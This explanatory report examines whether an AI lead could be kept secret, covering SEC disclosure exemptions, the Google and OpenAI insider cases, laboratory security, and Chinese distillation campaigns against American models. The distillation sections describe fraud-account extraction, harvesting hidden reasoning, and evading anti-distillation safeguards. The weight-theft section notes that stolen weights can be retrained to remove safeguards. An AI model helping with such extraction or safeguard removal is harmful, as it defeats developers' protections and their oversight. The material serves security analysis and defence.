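The most common way to withhold information is to redact a contract. SEC rules let a company redact terms in an attached contract if they are not material and the company treats them as confidential. The company doesn't need permission first, but SEC staff can ask to see the full text. Redaction is suitable for chip prices and delivery details, but not for the total of a commitment that could determine whether the company survives.

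Anthropic's experience suggests that investors do not tolerate large gaps in a prospectus for long. Its table of contractual obligations was blank in the original draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. While it was blank, Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. Anthropic filled in the table a week after the public filing. Some commentators had also accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz thought this unfair, because the 26 days between the end of the quarter and the filing were too few to prepare figures to the required standard.

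Rule 171 under the Securities Act goes further and forbids a company to put classified information (information whose disclosure the state restricts by law for national security) in a prospectus. Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 does the same for the reports that listed companies file afterwards. In place of the missing material, the company normally submits a statement from a government agency that the material is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. If that statement is public, a rival can infer that there is something to look for, as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers.

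These rules do not let a company decide for itself that its work is a state secret. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a laboratory trains with investors' money for ordinary customers normally falls outside these limits, unless the laboratory does the work for the government or under its control.

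The most unusual exemption is Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act. It releases a listed company from its duties to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls when the company is cooperating with a federal agency on national security. It applies only if the head of the agency has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the intelligence committees of Congress a yearly summary. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to authorise such directives. The public cannot tell how often agencies use them. The exemption covers a company's records and controls, and does not in itself permit the company to deceive investors.

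A listed company must normally report a material cyberattack, which could include a theft of model weights, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The standard delays add up to at most 120 days, about as long as the shortest estimates of the American lead.

### How secret aircraft appear in public accounts

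Disclosures by American defence contractors show how these exemptions work in practice. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, announced a further loss of $950 million on a classified programme in its aeronautics division. It did not name the aircraft or explain what it was for. But American accounting rules require a contractor to record the whole expected loss on a contract as soon as it expects costs to exceed the price, so the loss appeared in its quarterly results.

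Lockheed's accounts therefore revealed that the programme existed, roughly how badly it was going, and that the company had agreed to bear cost overruns, but not the aircraft's design or performance. In the terms used for AI, the accounts revealed the programme's existence but kept its method and most of its level secret. Lockheed's shares fell by about 11% that day, although roughly $650 million of losses on other programmes also contributed.

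Investors accept the secrecy because the programme is a small part of the company. The loss equalled about 1.3% of Lockheed's 2024 sales of $71 billion, and most of Lockheed's other products are public. The customer, the American government, is also unlikely to run out of money. A frontier laboratory would be asking investors to accept secrecy about its main product, and would still have to find customers.

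Large spending would also show up in a prospectus. If Anthropic had put $3 billion into a classified training project in the first half of 2026, it would have added about half to the roughly $5.93 billion it spent on training, research and internal use. Even if the prospectus had not listed the project separately, total compute spending would have been a third higher without any matching product or revenue, and analysts would have asked why.

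### Could a laboratory raise hundreds of billions in secret?

Public investors would probably not provide that much money under these exemptions. Even after Anthropic disclosed its revenue, contracts and risks, they paid $81.3 billion for its shares, which is only about 9% of its commitments. If the government classified the capabilities of Anthropic's best models, investors would have to value the company on its older products. Lenders might be easier to persuade because they can take the chips as security, but they would still want evidence of a customer.

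Private investors can sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic raised $30 billion from them in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But one of the lead investors was GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore, so a state trying to hide a lead would have to decide which foreign governments could see the accounts. In November AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. All six are listed companies that must report to their own shareholders, and Amazon's quarterly report already records its investment in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

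A laboratory could more easily keep a smaller project secret if the government were the customer. If an agency paid $5 billion a year for a classified model, that would be about 7% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, and investors could judge the company on the other 93%. They might accept a line in the accounts for classified government work, as Lockheed's shareholders do. The accounts would show the revenue without revealing what the model could do.

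## The Google and OpenAI insider cases: staff, contractors and spies

Two criminal cases in San Francisco show how hard it is for an AI laboratory to stop employees from copying its research or eavesdropping on discussions of it. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. His trial has not begun.

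### Ding's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He copied confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that he copied more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets among them.

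According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the files Ding stole described Google's own AI chips, its systems that use other AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding thus took methods for getting more out of compute. The department does not describe any theft of model weights or training algorithms.

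Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The Wire China reports that pasting removed the authors' names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, or about two billion over the 346 days of Ding's copying. His documents were roughly one in 1.7 million of these.

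Meanwhile, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build computing platforms for training large models. While he was in China raising money, an intern scanned his badge at Google so that he seemed to be at work. His laptop's internet address showed that he was abroad, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

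Google first questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, after noticing that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. He said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. In late December someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing, where he boasted in his slides of his work on Google's computing platform. Google suspended his access about an hour later. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing.

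Google caught Ding nineteen months after his first upload, a period more than twice as long as the longest current estimate of the American lead in AI. It caught him only because he promoted himself in a public talk. A spy has no reason to do that, so the cases that reach court probably underrepresent careful thieves.

### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven of ordinary trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months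 after the last of these uploads.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The reported fine is $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* but $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. He is appealing his conviction.

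It is unclear how much China gained, if anything. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, though he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The expert was working for Ding, but a Chinese company had made a similar point earlier, when it turned Ding down for a job. It told his recruiter that Google's infrastructure was mostly built in-house and that people used to it might not adapt elsewhere.

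Ding's sentence seems unlikely to deter a determined thief. Rongshu had offered him about $14,000 a month, so the restitution equals about 13 months' pay. Another engineer, who had consulted stolen files while working for a Chinese start-up, was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

### The recorder at OpenAI

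On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a socket behind a television. The company then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the complaint, he had left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building before his arrest. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

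Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports that prosecutors have since said they found over 160 hours of recordings on his laptop. They say the recordings cover dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. He also allegedly used AI to transcribe the recordings and photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. Staff often discussed confidential research, business plans and work with governments in the room. If the allegations are true, a rival could learn from the recordings about unreleased models and future plans, which Ding's engineering files did not cover.

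Prosecutors have alleged that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had contacts with the Saudi state, but they have not charged him with spying for it. In October they said that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets his wife and baby used to leave the United States the day after his arrest. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a filing in which they said he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government, or both. In November they added that he had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister and had searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry.

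However, prosecutors told the court that month that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, had taken trade secrets or was working for another country. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable. Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

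On 27 October a grand jury indicted the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters for illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court. Further charges remain possible, because a prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

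### What researchers can lawfully take with them

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

A specific trade secret stays legally protected even if an employee only remembers it, but that protection is often hard to enforce. California law voids almost all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining competitors, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states. California's courts also don't let an employer block a move on the ground that the employee will inevitably use what he knows. The employer has to show that he took or misused a particular secret, which is hard if he copied nothing.

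Non-competes could protect a lead if California allowed them. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, which is longer than the current AI gap between the United States and China. But a year of idleness is hard on researchers, and ambitious ones might refuse a job with that condition.

Competition for researchers became fierce in 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's recruits included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's o1. Some researchers also return to former employers, as Barret Zoph and Luke Metz did in January 2026 when they left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up they had helped found, and went back to OpenAI.

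The most useful thing insiders remember may be which methods failed. Suppose ten methods look equally promising but only one works in a large model. A laboratory that tries them one at a time will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a newcomer remembers which one worked, the laboratory needs only one attempt and avoids most of the expensive large-scale tests, even if the newcomer brings no code.

Departures are also frequent enough to matter. If 100 people know a method and each has a 1% chance of leaving in any month (an invented figure), about six will leave within half a year, and the chance that nobody leaves is about 0.2% (0.99⁶⁰⁰). If only ten people know it, the chance that nobody leaves is 55%. This calculation overstates the danger to a national lead, because most people who leave an American laboratory join another American one. Their knowledge stays in the country, but it spreads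 to more companies, and a foreign intelligence service can target the one with the weakest security.

Some researchers do leave for Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, left in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In December 2025, Tencent, another Chinese technology company, named the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Moves like these are legal, and searching a laptop can't recover what an experienced researcher has learned.

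### Contractors and training data

Laboratories also share secrets with freelancers they don't employ directly. Data contractors recruit large numbers of these freelancers to write examples, set problems and grade a model's answers. The instructions they receive can reveal information about post-training, including which skills a laboratory is working on, what it counts as a good answer and where its model still fails.

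Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, one of the largest contractors, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some described confidential work for Google and xAI. In the same month Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, so Scale's other customers now had a contractor partly owned by a competitor. Google and OpenAI moved to reduce or end their work with Scale.

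Mercor, a rival contractor, confirmed in spring 2026 that attackers had reached it through LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models, after hackers tampered with the program. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. It is not publicly known whether any laboratory's training material reached a competitor or a foreign state. But the breach exposed a weakness that a laboratory cannot fix alone, because one contractor may work for several laboratories at once.

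### Are all the laboratories penetrated?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China has penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. They rely largely on interviews with unnamed people, including former intelligence officials and laboratory staff, who describe lax security and explain why China would want to exploit it. This is good evidence that China could get in and some evidence that it has, but the Harrises do not identify an agent or a stolen file in each laboratory.

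The word "all" also makes this a strong claim. If each of the five laboratories that CSET lists had an independent 80% chance of harbouring a foreign agent, the chance that all five did would be 33%. To be 90% sure that all five did, one would have to be about 98% sure about each. The chances are not independent, since the same intelligence services target every laboratory, which makes the claim somewhat easier to believe.

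Prosecutors have charged an employee of Google and an employee of OpenAI, but no court has found that either man worked for a state. But states do recruit insiders at American technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics.

A lack of known cases is weak evidence of security, because companies can keep breaches quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details from a forum where employees discussed its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could,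 too* (2024). The public learned of the theft more than a year later. A government planning to hide a lead should probably assume that at least one laboratory is penetrated, even if there is little evidence that any particular one is.

### Security measures and their cost

Laboratories have tightened security since R1 came out. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting each sensitive project to approved staff, who could not discuss it with colleagues outside the group. OpenAI had also put fingerprint locks on some rooms and kept some of its technology on offline computers. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to approve access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

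Limiting how fast data can leave a network protects weights much better than methods. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so copying them at a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second would take almost eight days, long enough for somebody to notice. A one-page description of a training method would get through in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also memorize it.

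Background checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who joined Google in 2019 but first wrote to a recruiter in China in August 2020 and began copying files in 2022. Checks would have to continue for as long as someone works on secrets, as they do for government staff with security clearances, and colleagues would have to report one another's foreign contacts. The AI assistants that laboratories give their staff need limits too. Prosecutors say that Alfozan repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. An assistant that can search calendars and messages across the company defeats the purpose of compartments unless it shows each employee only what they are already allowed to see.

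Compartments slow research because they stop people from learning that a colleague has already solved their problem or tried an idea and failed. Laboratories can tolerate less of this delay than Groves could, because a lead of four to eight months disappears quickly if secrecy slows the leader's own work.

Much of the burden of guarding against insiders falls on foreign-born staff. Federal and California law bar OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality, and its head of security, Matt Knight, said in 2024 that the company needs "the best and brightest minds" despite the risks. Restricting hiring by nationality would do serious harm to American AI. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than the 37% from the United States.

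Suspicion can also drive away the people whose knowledge a country wants to keep. Under its China Initiative, which ran until 2022, the Justice Department brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. In the 1950s Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer educated in the United States, left during the anti-communist scare and helped China to build its first satellite and intercontinental missile. One of Ding's employees in China compared their own hardships to Qian's, and Ding quickly changed the subject.

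### China's travel limits

China has tried to stop its researchers from carrying knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the first described advice rather than a formal ban.

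American companies could hardly copy these limits, since they have no legal power to keep an employee in the country. The limits reduce Chinese researchers' contact with foreign colleagues and probably make it harder for China to persuade those working abroad to come home. They could also help a rival guess who is doing sensitive work, because researchers who publish under their own names and then stop appearing at foreign conferences leave a gap like the one Flyorov found in the physics journals.

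## The distillation campaigns: copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a laboratory without recruiting its staff, because the laboratory sells its models' answers to the public. The rival can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. In 2026, however, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission.

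### How distillation works

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of tasks, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to write the rest. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training reduces

L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

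where *x* is the task, *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives each token after seeing everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, the penalty for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.5. After enough examples, the student tends to tackle new tasks in the teacher's way too.

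A useful set of examples can be small. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, written two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples.

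A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude models grade answers against a checklist. The grades could serve as rewards for DeepSeek's own model. Other laboratories allegedly had Claude write tasks for their models to practise on.

A customer never sees a model's weights or training methods, but every answer is an example of a skill that the laboratory paid to develop. Answers that include the reasoning are much more useful for copying a model than final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small Meta model of 3 billion weights, which initially solved 0.76% of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on step-by-step reasoning from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google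 models raised it to between 52% and 55%. Summaries of the reasoning helped the small model less than the full text but still improved it, so by showing only a summary of o1's chain of thought, OpenAI made distillation harder but did not prevent it.

### The American allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on it without permission. It attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", partly because technical data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to specific DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within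 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the numbers Anthropic published for individual laboratories.

| Laboratory | Reported in | Period of the count | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | not given | over 3.4 million |
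| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model. Only part of that material is known to have gone into training.

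The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

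The agencies judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%, and saying that the government knew is a weaker charge than saying that it directed the companies. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed, including a January 2026 policy package from eight government agencies on AI in manufacturing, encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

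On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract reasoning that the company hides from customers. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for tighter chip controls. Both are probably right that large-scale copying took place, since two companies and three agencies describe the same pattern, but outsiders cannot check the counts.

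### "A common practice"

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. It called distillation "a common practice" that American companies use too, accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly in AI, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry also considers the method neutral and the accusations without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

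The ministry is right that American companies learn from other companies' models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to use them. American laboratories have also trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

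The strongest part of the American complaint therefore concerns false accounts and broken terms of use rather than distillation itself. Chinese officials seem to accept a similar distinction. According to Reuters, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

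Washington has threatened more action against distillation itself than it has taken. The White House issued a warning in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on that list over distillation.

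### How much of a model gets through

Researchers can measure how much a student learns by comparing it with its teacher:

share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this formula to models with fewer than a billion weights that learned to summarise text. Distillation closed 92% of the gap in matching the right length, but only 12% in staying faithful to the original. A student apparently learns the form of a good answer much more easily than its accuracy.

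The same seems to hold for mathematics. In *The Distillation Game*, the student's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%. Training on questions and final answers alone brought it to 11%. If the teachers had solved every problem, the best student would have closed about 54% of the gap to its teacher on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. Both shares would be somewhat larger if the teachers had missed some problems.

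Larger students may gain less. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained four students to match a stronger model's probabilities. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, gained 4.3 points on a test of olympiad problems. A student with 4 billion weights gained nothing, although it still failed more than half the problems, and one with 8 billion lost a point. Programming scores rose at every size, but by only 0.6 points for the largest. These results may not hold for Chinese frontier models, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more and can absorb much more varied material. Anthropic says it got large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it did not publish the scores with that claim.

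The campaigns collected enough material to matter. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 examples after the first rounds of reinforcement learning, so the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported in February could have provided only a modest share of a similar set. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the number of R1 examples. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens at $15 per million (both invented figures), Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. Anthropic spent roughly $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The comparison is crude, because the answers do not contain everything Anthropic's spending produced, but it shows why a follower would want to distil.

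Sceptics think a model's answers mainly help a copier get started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the American AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data early in post-training and get the big gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by more than sixty points without any examples of reasoning, which supports this view. The essay also argues that Chinese experts could write equally good material, and that Chinese laboratories, like Zyphra, distil because it is cheaper. But a strong teacher model can also supply tasks and grades for reinforcement learning, so the two methods overlap.

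A particular teacher model also becomes less valuable over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers Claude Opus 4.6 unusually good to learn from because it was better than its competitors at long tasks involving tools, but expects that advantage to shrink within months as other models catch up. A laboratory that wants to keep its best skill secret therefore loses most if rivals can copy it right after launch.

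Distillation does not replace compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation affect post-training, and so the smaller releases between generations, while limits on compute affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training will take over half of leading laboratories' compute by the end of 2026. If so, distillation can still save a great deal of compute.

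The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say that Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. New American rules on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and could push the release into 2027. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model, that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These accounts suggest that compute matters more than distillation, though companies under pressure have reason to choose their explanations carefully. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

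An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the measurements better. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Without answers from American models, the gap would probably be longer, perhaps by a few months. Distillation alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead, since the model it copies has to exist first. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

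### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets every skill the model has, including skills that a distiller would never have thought to ask about. The thief also avoids the cost of developing it. At $2 an hour, the compute in Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would cost about $100 million, not counting the research that made the run possible. The thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and could also use it to train other models, asking it any number of questions without an account that somebody might close.

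Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to prevent such a theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research institute. They found 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
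| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary spying operations |
| SL5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations |

No laboratory publicly states its security level (SL) on RAND's scale, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The best indication is the set of safeguards that Anthropic announced in May 2025. Its policy at that time aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company, which would put it at about SL3. A state trying to hide a national lead would need SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, which implies that the laboratories have not yet reached it.

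Weights are still easier to guard than methods in principle. They are a single file that staff rarely need to read, and a laboratory can encrypt it and keep it in a few protected systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

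In practice the file has many copies. A laboratory has to load its weights onto chips wherever it serves customers, so it has more places to protect as a model gains customers. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several other companies. According to the FAR.AI talk, laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expects them to move the weights entirely into data centres.

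Stolen weights would wipe out the lead at once if the thief had enough chips to use them, whereas distillation shortens it gradually. But a rival wouldn't learn from either how to build the next model. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret could recover its lead with the next generation, unless the stolen model was good enough at AI research to help the thief catch up.

### What closing access would cost

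Laboratories can make distillation harder without shutting out customers. They look for unusual patterns of use, check new customers' identities, hide their models' full reasoning and share warnings with competitors. The American agencies also recommend slightly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. This is risky because a laboratory that wrongly suspects an honest business will sell it worse answers without telling it.

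Stronger protection at one laboratory can also send distillers to another, so a national lead is only as secure as the least protected American model near the frontier. Anthropic says the safeguards on its Fable model led Z.ai to give up trying to copy the model's hacking skills and turn to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, which Z.ai considered less well protected.

Keeping a model off the market protects better against distillation. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A laboratory that used its best model only in-house could delay distillation by several months, because rivals would have no answers to copy.

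But a laboratory that holds back its best model risks losing customers to competitors, and one that stopped selling altogether would lose the income that pays for its chips. The cash Anthropic held before its share sale and the money it raised in November together cover only about a quarter of its $895 billion of commitments. It expects customers to pay for most of the rest, and each customer will receive answers that could be used to train another model.

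## Unreleased models that became public knowledge in 2026

A laboratory that keeps its best model off the market prevents rivals from seeing the model's answers, but people may still learn that the model exists. In 2026 the public learned of at least four frontier models that were not on general sale. The table shows the time from the start of each model's training, where the company has given a date, to the day the public could read about it.

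| Model | How it became known | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Draft announcement on an open server | 26 March | Unknown, but training had finished |
| Research prototype (OpenAI) | Break-in at Hugging Face, then OpenAI's admission | 21 July | 3 to 12 weeks |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Company announcement | 8 September | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Newspaper report of a cancelled release | 28 September | Unknown, probably a few months at most |

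### A draft announcement on an open server

Claude Mythos became public because the software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files publicly accessible unless somebody changed a setting. This left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone. Two security researchers found a draft post among them announcing the model, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic blamed human error, closed public access to the files and confirmed that the model existed.

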